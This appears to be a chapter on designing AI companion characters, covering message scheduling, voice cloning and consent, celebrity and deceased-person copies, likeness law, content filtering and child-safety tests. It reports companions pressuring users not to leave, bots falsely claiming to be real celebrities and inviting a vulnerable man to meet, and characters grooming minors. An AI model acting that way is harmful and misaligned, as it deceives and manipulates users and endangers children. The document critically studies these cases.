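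6. Only now does the program call the model, which may write a message or decline. The program sends the text only if the model has explicitly marked it for sending.
7. Every such message has a "Not now" button. The first press starts a 14-day pause, and the second switches the messages off until Sam turns them on again.

Suppose Sam has switched the messages on and last writes on Monday at 19:30. The first check that calls the model is on Tuesday at 20:00. Nora writes that she has found him a second-hand saddle, and at 20:05 Sam presses "Not now". Over the next two weeks the timer goes off 336 times, and each time the program stops at step 3 without calling the model. The pause ends on a Tuesday at 20:05, but the next check falls in the quiet hours, so the earliest Nora can write is Wednesday at 09:00.

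Suppose the program still enforced the quiet hours but relied on a line in the prompt for the pause: "Sam has asked you not to write for two weeks." If Sam stayed away, the program would call the model at each of its 12 daily checks, or 168 times in total. Even if the model followed the instruction 99% of the time, and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one unwanted message would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 82%. With one check a day, the chance would still be 13%.

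Sam can keep talking to Nora during the pause, since it covers only the messages she starts. The program should leave the refusal out of her memories so she doesn't greet him with a remark about it. The schedule is weakest when Sam types his refusal instead of pressing the button, because code can't reliably tell whether "maybe later" means no. A model has to classify the message, as in Leon. The program should treat doubtful cases as refusals, since a mistaken pause does Sam little harm if he can lift it himself.

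Some users will dislike having unprompted messages off by default. The woman whose companion looked up the school would have missed that moment without a timer, and a withdrawn person might benefit from a greeting they would never have asked for. But an unprompted message interrupts someone without permission and can arrive at a bad time. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her real boyfriend's city when her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. A clear invitation to switch the messages on would preserve most of the benefit.

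Letting users set their own limits on unprompted messages suits people with different routines, and a cap protects those who would otherwise ask for a message every hour. The cap will frustrate some adults who know what they want, but starting with few messages is easier than taking them away later. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user told her companion that she used to get messages, gifts and poems and was disappointed that they had stopped. If users could inspect the schedule, Sam could see when a pause ends and what triggered a message. A line saying "sent after 24 hours of silence" might spoil the effect for some people, so it could appear only when they tap for it.

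### Characters that don't want the user to leave

Some companions also pressure users who are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this on six apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, or implied the companion would suffer.

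The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. The average for all six is 31%.

Some of these replies are less serious than others, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" The companies also may not have designed all of them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of them probably written by users, and possessive characters are popular. The audit can't show whether a clingy reply came from the character's definition, the company's instructions or the model's own tendencies. Flourish produced none of these replies, which shows that a companion can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

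To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. (The neutral reply was slightly different there.)

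| The companion's reply | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Complains about getting no answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |

The paper also reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that can only refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold at most. People spent much of the extra time trying to leave. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. The researchers' analysis pointed to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, as reasons for the extra engagement.

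The most effective reply, a hint that there was one more thing to say, did not significantly raise people's intention to quit. A company that watches only its usage and cancellation figures would therefore have no reason to remove it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises a later version of the research, reports that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they suspect manipulation, which gives them some protection.

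A minute and a half is not much time, and participants in the experiment had known the companion for only fifteen minutes. The pressure can be much worse in a long relationship. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study tried to leave a possessive Character.AI boyfriend, he threatened to kill himself. Another user had based him on a character with a mental illness, from a book the woman didn't know. The threat may have suited the story, but it left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

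A platform could forbid characters from showing any jealousy or distress when a user disengages, as *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends. This rule has few drawbacks for a companion that offers support. In fiction, it would spoil many break-up scenes that users want to play, and a model can't always distinguish an "I'm leaving" that refers to the scene from one that refers to the app. An exit button outside the story would remove this ambiguity, and the program could respond to it by closing the chat without calling the model, so the character can't reply.

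## Voices and copies of real people

Nora has so far existed only as text. If her author gives her a voice, software may build it from a recording of a real person. Some authors also copy the person's name, face and manner.

### Three ways to get a voice

The simplest choice is a preset, a voice that the company supplies to all its users. Presets raise few questions of consent if the company has hired the speakers, but a preset will make Nora sound like many other characters.

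A designed voice starts from a written description. OpenAI offers voice design to developers and suggests describing qualities such as accent, age, pitch, texture and pace. An author might ask for "a woman in her late fifties with a low, slightly hoarse voice who speaks briskly". The software generates a voice and saves it, so Nora sounds the same the next day. Xoul AI, a character platform, produces three versions from a description and lets the author pay to keep one. Designed voices suit invented characters because the author can write the voice along with everything else.

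A voice clone imitates a particular person. Many current systems are "zero-shot", which means they can copy a speaker who wasn't in their training data. They have learned from many other speakers how voices differ, so they need only a short sample to generate new sentences in the same voice. OpenAI warns that its model also copies the speaker's energy, pauses and habits, so a sample read in a bored voice will make Nora sound bored.

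Digital Trends' *How to use voice in Character.AI* specifies a clip of 10 to 15 seconds for cloning a voice, which is as long as some voicemail greetings. Anyone with such a recording of a colleague or an ex-partner could try to clone their voice, so preventing misuse depends largely on what proof of consent the platform requires. Vyond's *How do I create a voice* describes one of the stricter procedures, in which users of a video-making tool must record a consent statement that includes a numeric code.

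| Service | Who can clone a voice | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, according to Digital Trends | Users with a 10 to 15 second clip | None among the steps listed |
| Xoul AI | Users with a recording | A click to confirm that they have the legal rights |
| Vyond | Users with a recording | A spoken statement with a numeric code |
| OpenAI | Approved customers only | A set spoken phrase, in the same voice as the sample |

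According to an undated Digital Trends guide, Character.AI users can make a voice public, and strangers can then give it to their own characters, though the feature may have changed since. Someone who lets a friend clone their voice for one bedtime story could therefore have it used for characters they never agreed to voice. Platforms with a shared voice library should ask the speaker for separate consent before publishing a voice, and let them withdraw that consent later.

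### What proof of consent proves

Some services have only a rule about consent. Mistral's *Voices* forbids customers to clone a voice without explicit consent, while AICord's *Voice cloning* invites paying users to clone "your own or someone else's voice" for their characters. A rule gives the company grounds to remove a clone after the speaker complains, but the speaker has to find out about the clone first.

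Xoul AI's click has another weakness. The site warns users not to clone celebrities or voice actors if they don't own the rights to the clip, but owning a recording is different from having the speaker's permission. A game studio may own every line an actor recorded for a villain without the actor having agreed to a synthetic version. This matters a great deal for character platforms because many of their characters, such as Scaramouche, come from games and animation, and cloning their voices means cloning the voices of the actors who play them.

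OpenAI's procedure comes closer to getting consent from the right person. The speaker reads a fixed sentence saying that they own the voice and consent to the copy, and OpenAI rejects the request if the wording differs or the sample comes from someone else. This shows that both recordings are of the same voice, but not who the speaker is, and someone could try to clone the voice with a tool that has weaker checks and have the clone read the sentence. Vyond's code makes it harder to reuse an old recording of consent, but a clone could presumably read out a code too. A stricter service could add a live call and a test for synthetic speech, but this would deter some honest users.

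ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a different safeguard, which tries to detect and block clones that resemble prominent public figures. It can work even if the user lies, but it protects only people famous enough to be on its list.

Designed voices can resemble real people too. OpenAI tells developers not to ask for an imitation of a named person or a fictional character, but an author can describe a famous voice without naming its owner. Preset voices can also lead to disputes over resemblance. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like her, after she had turned down an offer to voice the product. OpenAI said it had hired another actress and had not meant to imitate Johansson, but it withdrew the voice.

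### What a familiar voice carries over

If a cloned voice made people see a character as the person they knew, a platform could borrow trust simply by choosing the right recording. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, tested this and found little sign of it. They distinguish three possible effects:

- **Identity activation:** the listener recognises the voice and recalls things about its owner.
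- **Trait transfer:** the listener attributes some of the owner's traits to the character, such as patience.
- **Person reconstruction:** the listener sees the character as having much the same personality as the owner.

In the first study, 17 students rated a lecturer whose course they were taking. They then rated an animated character twice, once with a clone of the lecturer's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. The character looked the same and spoke the same kind of material each time. The second study repeated this online with 65 people from two content creators' communities.

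Kuch and colleagues measured transfer as the distance between a student's ratings of the lecturer and the character. Suppose a student rates the lecturer 5 for agreeableness and the character 3 when it has the stranger's voice, a distance of 2. If the student rates the character 4 when it has the lecturer's voice, the distance falls to 1, meaning the student rated the character as more like the lecturer.

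With the lecturer's voice, the average distance fell from 2.56 to 1.96 for likability and from 1.74 to 1.28 for agreeableness. It did not change significantly for competence or the other four personality traits. In the second study, the distance fell only for extraversion, from 1.19 to 1.02, and not for likability, agreeableness, competence or trust.

Even these effects may be due to chance. The second study tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If voices had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance of at least one significant result. The p-value for extraversion was .041, just under the usual threshold of .05.

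All the students knew the lecturer, so the study also can't separate the effect of knowing a voice from the effect of how it sounds. If the lecturer has a pleasant voice, the clone could make the character more likable to anyone, and so bring it closer to a lecturer whom students already like. Playing the same two clones to people who had never met the lecturer would settle this.

The comments in the second study give better evidence of identity activation. Participants mentioned recognising the known voice 17 times, often while pointing out how it differed from the original. They mentioned the character's stiff face about as often, 15 times with the stranger's voice and 13 times with the known one, and some found it unsettling. Kuch and colleagues conclude that a familiar voice makes people expect a particular person, which can make them notice everything that doesn't fit.

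These results apply to short clips with a visible avatar. The students heard about 14 seconds of standard test sentences, and the online participants heard about 43 seconds of trivia. Several participants said this wasn't enough to judge a personality. A companion can talk for hours, and its definition may also include the real person's opinions, jokes and turns of phrase. A phone call also has no stiff avatar face to make the imitation less convincing. Kuch and colleagues note that the effect may differ for a close friend or a parent, whom they didn't test.

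Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, tested whether people can hear emotion in a cloned voice. Seventeen Mandarin speakers listened to short neutral sentences and judged whether the speaker was happy, angry, afraid or sad. They recognised every emotion except fear more accurately in a real voice than in an artificial one. When an artificial voice belonged to someone they knew, they recognised happiness better, but not the other emotions, and took longer to recognise fear.

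The person the listeners knew couldn't act the emotions reliably, so Xu and colleagues recorded a broadcasting student and used software to transfer the rise and fall of the student's voice to the familiar one. A cheap clone of someone's mother might have the same fault of borrowed emotion, and sound like her while being cheerful in a way she never was.

### Talking compared with typing

Users often choose a voice hoping the character will feel closer. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested how talking to a chatbot affects people in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Hidden instructions made the neutral voice professional and emotionally distant, and the engaging one livelier than usual. They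 also randomly assigned people personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), follows the first version of the study by Fang and colleagues. It reports that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent, and showed fewer signs of problematic use, than text users who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time. With longer use, however, people with the neutral voice socialised less than text users and showed more problematic use. The study's revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of voice or text, so the earlier finding that voice reduces loneliness shouldn't guide a design.

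Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time is risky, because the voice can affect how long people talk. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice keeps people talking who would otherwise have stopped, the sort of person who talks for an hour will differ from group to group.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse in both versions. In the companion paper's analysis, the heaviest users socialised less by the end and became more emotionally dependent. Heavy use may not be the cause, since someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and none averaged as much as half an hour, far less than Ayrin spent with Leo.

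Participants were slightly less lonely on average after the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT was the reason. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined finished. Participants got one of two preset voices at random, and nobody wrote a character for the trial, so it doesn't test how people respond to a voice they designed for a companion they love.

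The companion paper also examined heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode outside the trial. Most conversations contained few emotional cues, and a small group of users accounted for a large share of those cues. People who had filled in custom instructions, the settings Ayrin used, showed much the same pattern as people who hadn't. Most custom instructions probably have nothing to do with companionship, so the group's average would hide a user like Ayrin.

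The topic may matter more than the voice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed the same 981 people and found that their preference shifted from talking with humans to AI only when the conversations turned personal. In a smaller experiment by Liu and Wei (2026), *From Voice to Valor*, 125 students talked to a companion every day for two weeks by text, a machine-like voice or a humanlike voice. In preliminary results, the humanlike voice made the companion seem more intelligent but had no direct effect on the students' social confidence.

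A realistic voice can therefore change how a character seems without measurably changing the user's life. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) recommends studying these two effects separately and describes software that attaches a moving avatar to a commercial voice assistant. Researchers could use this software to test what a face adds to a voice.

### Meta's celebrity characters

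*Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, a Reuters investigation from August 2025, describes the best-known case of copied celebrities. Reuters found dozens of these characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including copies of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's character tool, and a Meta product leader had made at least three, including two Swifts labelled as parodies.

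Over several weeks of tests, the characters often insisted that they were the real people. They routinely made sexual advances and suggested meeting. One of the Swift "parodies" invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus. When testers asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters produced realistic images of the women in baths or lingerie. Users could also publish characters of child actors.

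Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged that the tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any images of the children. Meta's rules banned "direct impersonation", but Stone defended celebrity characters that carried a parody label. Some of the celebrity characters Reuters found had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen characters, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story came out and declined to explain why.

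Meta had removed its employee's characters earlier, soon after Reuters began trying them. Stone described them as part of product testing, but Meta's own counters showed more than 10 million interactions with them, a total that includes interactions with some invented characters. Because a Meta employee made these characters, it is hard to blame the case on users who ignored the rules.

Labelling these characters as parody did little good. A parody comments on its subject, usually by exaggeration, and a Swift character that flirts with a stranger and claims to be the real singer doesn't do that. The label also appears on the character's profile, while the claim comes during a conversation. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, told Reuters that such characters could also endanger celebrities, since stars already have trouble with stalkers.

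A licence gives permission only for the uses it covers. In 2024 Meta introduced licensed voices for its assistant, including those of Judi Dench, John Cena and Kristen Bell. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play in some of these voices, although the company had assured the actors that it would prevent this. A platform that lets users attach licensed voices to their own characters needs to enforce the contract's limits for every character, including those written later.

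### Private people

Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, learned from an automatic search alert that somebody had made a Character.AI character with her full name and yearbook photograph. The profile described her as an expert on video games and technology. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, is a well-known games journalist, so the character's author or the software may have confused her with him. After Brian complained publicly, Character.AI removed the character and confirmed that the character had broken its rule against impersonation.

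Her father found the character only because it was public and used her real name. He had no reason to watch Character.AI, and a list of celebrities would not have included his daughter. A platform can't expect the families of private people to monitor it, but it can at least accept reports from people without an account, act before asking for extensive proof, and stop the same user from uploading the photograph again.

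Platforms differ on which real people users may recreate. JanitorAI bans attempts to recreate private individuals but permits widely recognised celebrities. It counts streamers, influencers and sex workers as private, even if they have a large audience. This protects people who have more exposure than an ordinary person but less legal help than a film star. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* requires express consent to impersonate any real individual, but permits parody under certain conditions.

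According to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, Character.AI forbids impersonating any real person, public or private, without permission. Yet Lee and Joseph's data include many chats with characters based on K-pop singers. Moderators may read "impersonates" narrowly, or the rule may be newer than some of the characters. Either way, a user writing a K-pop romance can't easily tell whether it is allowed.

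A complete ban would also prohibit some uses that seem harmless or even helpful. In Zheng and colleagues' study, for example, people talked to a simulated supervisor and a simulated ex-partner. People have long rehearsed conversations like these in their heads or in diaries. The real supervisor loses little if the character is private, has no photograph and goes by another name.

The case for allowing a private character is weaker when someone bases it on a colleague and uses it for sexual role play. Most people would object if they knew they had been copied this way, and even if nobody else sees the character, the platform stores the chats, which could leak. A cloned voice would make a leak worse, because the recording could pass for the colleague. A reasonable compromise would allow private, text-only characters inspired by people the author knows, but forbid photographs and sexual role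 play. The platform would have to rely partly on the author's honesty, since changing the name hides the resemblance from software as well as from other users.

### Characters of the dead

Some people base a character on someone who has died, using old messages, a description or a recording. The most common objection is that the character will stop them from accepting the death, but many grief researchers no longer think that mourners have to give up their bond with the dead. According to the theory of "continuing bonds", which became influential in the 1990s, a person can keep an inner relationship with someone who has died and still adapt to the loss. For example, people write letters to a dead parent, play back old voicemails and talk at the grave.

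The research on chatbots is limited. In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who were using chatbots. Some used the chatbot to simulate the dead person, while others used it as a listener, a friend or an emotional coach. This shows that a grieving person may want a sympathetic character more than a copy, and such a character avoids most of the problems of consent. The study can't show how the technology affects mourners in general, because it covered only ten people who had chosen to use chatbots, and people who tried one once and found it unbearable are less likely to take part in such a study.

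Unlike a letter or a voicemail, a character based on a real person produces new words. A character based on a father can give his blessing to a marriage he never knew about, perhaps partly because the model tends to agree with users. It can also invent a childhood holiday, and a daughter who hears enough invented stories may have trouble telling them from her own memories. Persona drift makes the character less like him over time, and she is likely to notice.

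Kuch and colleagues' findings suggest that a cloned voice could disappoint for the same reason. Listeners who knew a voice compared the clone with the original and commented on the differences, and a widow knows her husband's voice very well. Hearing his cloned voice could also be much more moving than hearing a lecturer read test sentences. We can't predict from results with strangers or teachers whether she would be disappointed or moved.

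Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, use invented examples to consider the interests of everyone involved. In one, a woman enjoys talking to a copy of her grandmother until it starts advertising a food delivery service. In another, a dying man secretly pays for a long subscription so that his children can talk to a copy of him. One child finds its messages exhausting but can't stop them without breaking the father's contract. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend asking for consent from both the person copied and the person who will talk to the copy, limiting the service to adults, and providing a dignified way to retire the copy.

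The strongest reason to allow these characters is that adults mourn differently, and nobody has shown that a private copy generally harms them. A platform should have a good reason to refuse someone who has ten years of a sister's messages and knows exactly what the software is doing. The case for refusing is stronger when other people can use the copy. A public character based on a dead private person, such as the one of Jennifer Crecente, lets strangers talk to a copy that the family never agreed to, and offers little in return.

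Consent is also easier to arrange before death. OpenAI's procedure requires the speaker to read the consent phrase aloud, so it would rule out a clone made only from old voicemails. A person with a terminal illness could still record the phrase and say who may use the voice, for how long and for what. Without such a record, a platform could allow text but no voice, and let other close relatives object. This would deny some mourners a voice that the dead person would have let them use, but relatives often disagree about what somebody would have wanted.

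### The law on likeness

In the United States, a person's rights over their identity, usually called the right of publicity, come mainly from state law. California bars companies from taking someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with an exception for work that turns it into something entirely new. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford University, told Reuters that Meta's characters didn't seem to qualify for this exception because they simply used the stars' images.

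Imitating a voice without using a recording can also break the law. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a Ford advertisement in which another singer had copied her voice. An author who describes a famous voice instead of cloning it may therefore still be liable, at least if the voice helps to sell something. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 expressly protects people's voices, including against simulation, and allows claims against people who distribute tools made mainly for unauthorised copying.

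These laws protect private people less well. California protects a person's identity for 70 years after death, but only if it had commercial value when they died or gained it through their death. This is usually true of an actor but not of an 18-year-old student.

Liability also depends on who made the character. Federal law protects platforms from many claims over what their users publish, but appeals courts disagree about whether that protection covers publicity rights claims. Chatbots complicate this further because the user writes the character's definition but the company's model generates the replies. The law would do little to protect Meta from claims over characters that its own employee made.

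A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would settle some of these questions. Members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025, and it had not become law by the end of that year. The April 2025 text gives every individual, famous or not, a right over highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or visual likeness, which can last for up to 70 years after death. It requires platforms to remove copies after a valid notice, and it makes exceptions for uses such as news and parody. It would not cover a character that imitates somebody only in writing, or one that combines text with an ordinary photograph, so it would have done little about the Crecente character.

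The Take It Down Act, which did become federal law in May 2025, is narrower. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers nudity and sexually explicit images, so a picture of an actress in lingerie may not qualify.

European law regulates copies of real people through privacy and disclosure rules. Under the EU's data protection rules, a living person's voice and photograph are personal data if the person is identifiable from them, so a company needs a legal basis to process them. These rules don't cover the dead, but individual countries can protect them. In Germany, publishing a person's picture requires their relatives' consent for ten years after the death. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to a machine where this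 isn't obvious, and that deepfakes, which are realistic artificial images, audio or video of real people, be labelled. The person copied may still object to a labelled deepfake. Denmark's government proposed a stronger right in 2025, which would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of themselves and would last for 50 years after death.

### What a platform can check

Matching names against a list of celebrities is easy and catches careless copies, but it misses deliberate misspellings and people who aren't famous, and it can wrongly block an invented character called Taylor. Matching faces can catch copies with misspelled names, but protecting private people this way would require a database of their faces, which is itself a privacy risk. A better way to protect private people is to check whether the portrait is a photograph of any real person, since most invented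 characters don't need one.

Such a test will still be wrong often enough to matter. As an invented example, suppose users publish 10,000 characters a day and 20 of them copy a private person. A detector that catches 90% of these copies and wrongly flags 2% of the other characters would flag 18 copies and about 200 characters that don't copy a private person. Only about 8% of its warnings would be right. The platform should therefore respond to a warning by asking for another picture or proof of consent before publication, and leave bans to a human reviewer.

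To decide whether a character is parody, a platform has to judge its content. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* considers parody and the involvement of public figures when somebody requests a removal. A chatbot platform could do the same, and require the joke to be clear from the conversation as well as the profile. A Taylor Swift character that reviews kitchen appliances in the style of a break-up song might be allowed, but one that offers to meet the user shouldn't be, even if it is labelled as parody.

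Every character based on a real person should also deny being that person when the user sincerely asks. Earlier in August 2025, Reuters had reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems. A Meta chatbot, a variant of a persona the company had developed with Kendall Jenner, had asked him to visit it in New York. He evidently set out to meet a real person, and had a fatal fall on the way.

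An instruction in the prompt makes the character likely to deny being the real person but doesn't guarantee it, and the character's own definition may work against the instruction. The program could keep a line above the chat, outside the story, that reads "AI character. Not Taylor Swift, and not connected with Taylor Swift." It could also check replies for real addresses and offers to meet, and block those replies before the user sees them. The check will sometimes interfere when fans write a scene backstage at a concert, but they could still have the scene with an invented singer or in an invented place.

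## Screening characters and limiting access for under-18s

An invented character can do harm too, so platforms check characters' text and pictures when authors publish them, as well as the conversations that follow. Some also keep under-18s out of part of the service, since a story that suits an adult may be wrong for a 13-year-old.

### What each check misses

Checking a character's definition takes little computing, because software has to read it only when the author publishes or edits the character. The check can find definitions in which the author openly asks for something the platform forbids. But many authors leave the definition empty, and a harmless one doesn't guarantee harmless replies. The check also doesn't show what an unpleasant character is for. According to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Character.AI's catalogue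 includes a "Toxic Girlfriend" as well as the popular Alice the Bully. A filter that removed every cruel character would also remove a harsh supervisor that someone wrote for practice.

The greeting is fixed text, so a platform can check what people will read when they open the chat. This works well for finding explicit content but less well for working out how old the characters are. A greeting that puts "you" in a school corridor with a secret crush may not make clear whether "you" are a pupil or a young teacher.

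Software can check a character's picture for nudity and compare it with databases of known abuse images. Checking the picture alone will not flag an ordinary photograph of a child, which is a serious problem when the character's greeting is romantic. The platform therefore has to check the name, picture and text together.

Platforms can check each of the model's replies before the user sees it, which works no matter who wrote the character. Many also check the user's messages. According to OODA Loop, by the end of 2024 Character.AI was also giving teenagers a separate model with stricter limits on romance, and showing a pop-up with a helpline when it detected a reference to suicide or self-harm.

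Explicit content is the easiest kind to detect in a reply. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) had 20 language models judge 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at finding explicit harm but were limited at finding implicit harm. Implicit harm can contain no word that a filter would flag, as when Nora tells Sam that his friends have never really liked him.

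Some harm also takes several messages to develop. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in 1,300 invented situations. In each, a simulated user tried to provoke a particular harmful behaviour from a companion written to suit that user. On average, the companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven. About 84% of the harmful seven-reply conversations became harmful only after the first reply, so a test of the first reply alone would have missed them.

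Ordinary users don't usually try to make a companion fail, so real rates should be much lower. But averaged over all conversation lengths, the rate was 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, so a platform may gain as much by choosing a better model as by adding a better filter. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also saw safeguards weaken as conversations went on. Two of the therapy characters it tested eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision.

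A check on the whole conversation can catch this kind of build-up, but it takes more computing, because software has to reread a growing text, and it means monitoring people's most private chats. It is also still unreliable. A detector that Liao and colleagues trained on the failures they had found scored 68 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms, compared with 37 for a general safety model working from the same categories. Some of the categories also suit a support app better than a drama. One is infidelity, which many romance writers use as a plot.

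### A filter and a million characters

As with the detector for copies of private people, most of a filter's warnings can be wrong when harmful characters are rare. Suppose a platform has one million characters and 1% of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

- Of the 10,000 harmful characters, the filter catches 9,500 and misses 500.
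- Of the 990,000 harmless characters, it wrongly flags 19,800.
- It flags 29,300 characters in total, and about a third of them are harmful.

If the platform deletes everything the filter flags, it will delete two harmless characters for every harmful one. Having people review the flagged characters instead, at two minutes each, would take about 977 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work for one person.

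The platform can make the filter stricter or more lenient, but either change has a cost.

| Filter | Harmful characters missed | Harmless characters flagged | Share of flagged characters that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 2,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| As above (95%, 2%) | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Strict (99%, 8%) | 100 | 79,200 | 11% |

The strict filter makes sense if a flag only hides a character from under-18s until someone reviews it, but the lenient one is fairer if a flag deletes the character and suspends its author.

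Reviewers can also start with the most-used characters. If use of the imaginary platform were as concentrated as on Character.AI, reviewing 16,000 characters would cover over 80% of use, and that is fewer characters than the filter flags. The platform could require a review when a character reaches, say, 1,000 interactions. Only the software would then check rarely used characters, including private ones, with which a single user may be deeply involved.

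### Fifty hours on children's accounts

In September 2025, two US campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published the best-known test of these safeguards, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and talked to Character.AI characters for about 50 hours. They registered the accounts as belonging to minors and restated the child's age in each conversation. The youngest persona, Olivia, was 12, but her account gave her age as 13 because the site didn't accept anyone younger.

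The researchers chose ten characters for each child, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions, and talked to each one for 15 minutes. They then spent another 30 to 60 minutes or more with each of the 26 that offered ideas of their own and asked questions. They counted 669 replies they considered harmful and sorted them into five categories, with advice from Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan.

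| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

In one conversation, a character presented as a 34-year-old art teacher confessed romantic feelings to Olivia. A filter blocked the sexual scene the character then tried to start, but not the secrecy and flattery that led up to it. In another conversation, a character presented as an autism therapist asked 13-year-old Emma how old she was, but the site blocked her from typing her age, the fact that most needed to affect the reply. The researchers also published their own character, which became available at once with no sign of a safety review.

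The total works out at about one harmful reply every five minutes, but this is not the rate an ordinary teenager would encounter. The researchers raised sensitive topics in some of the conversations, dropped the characters that gave dull answers, and didn't report how many replies they received in total. One bad conversation could also add dozens of replies to the count. Whatever the exact rate, the test does show that popular characters would court a child on an account registered to a minor.

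Character.AI first said that it had removed the user-made characters impersonating celebrities, and argued that the test accounts should have triggered its extra protections for minors (Newser, *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens*, 2025). If so, the protections either failed to start or didn't work well enough. By late October, the company had reviewed the findings and tried to reproduce them. It told Mashable that some of the conversations had broken its rules and others hadn't, and that it had refined some of its filters as a result (*Character.AI: No more chats for teens*, 2025).

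### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important lawsuit over a chatbot character concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had been struggling with his mental health and died by suicide in 2024. According to the lawsuit, he had fallen in love with a Character.AI version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, had sexualised conversations with it, and received replies that encouraged him to end his life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

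Users write many fan characters like Daenerys, but the company's model produces the replies. Garcia's case was mainly about the company's role. She argued that the app was unreasonably dangerous for children and that the company had not taken ordinary care.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would justify a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. It settled three points for the time being:

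- **Speech:** The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway let them rely on their users' rights but was "not prepared" to treat the model's output as speech "at this stage".
- **Product:** US law makes companies liable for defective products but usually doesn't count ideas or words as products. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and of ways to report a character. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the order held that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".
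- **Google:** The claims against Google could continue on the theory that it had made a component of the product.

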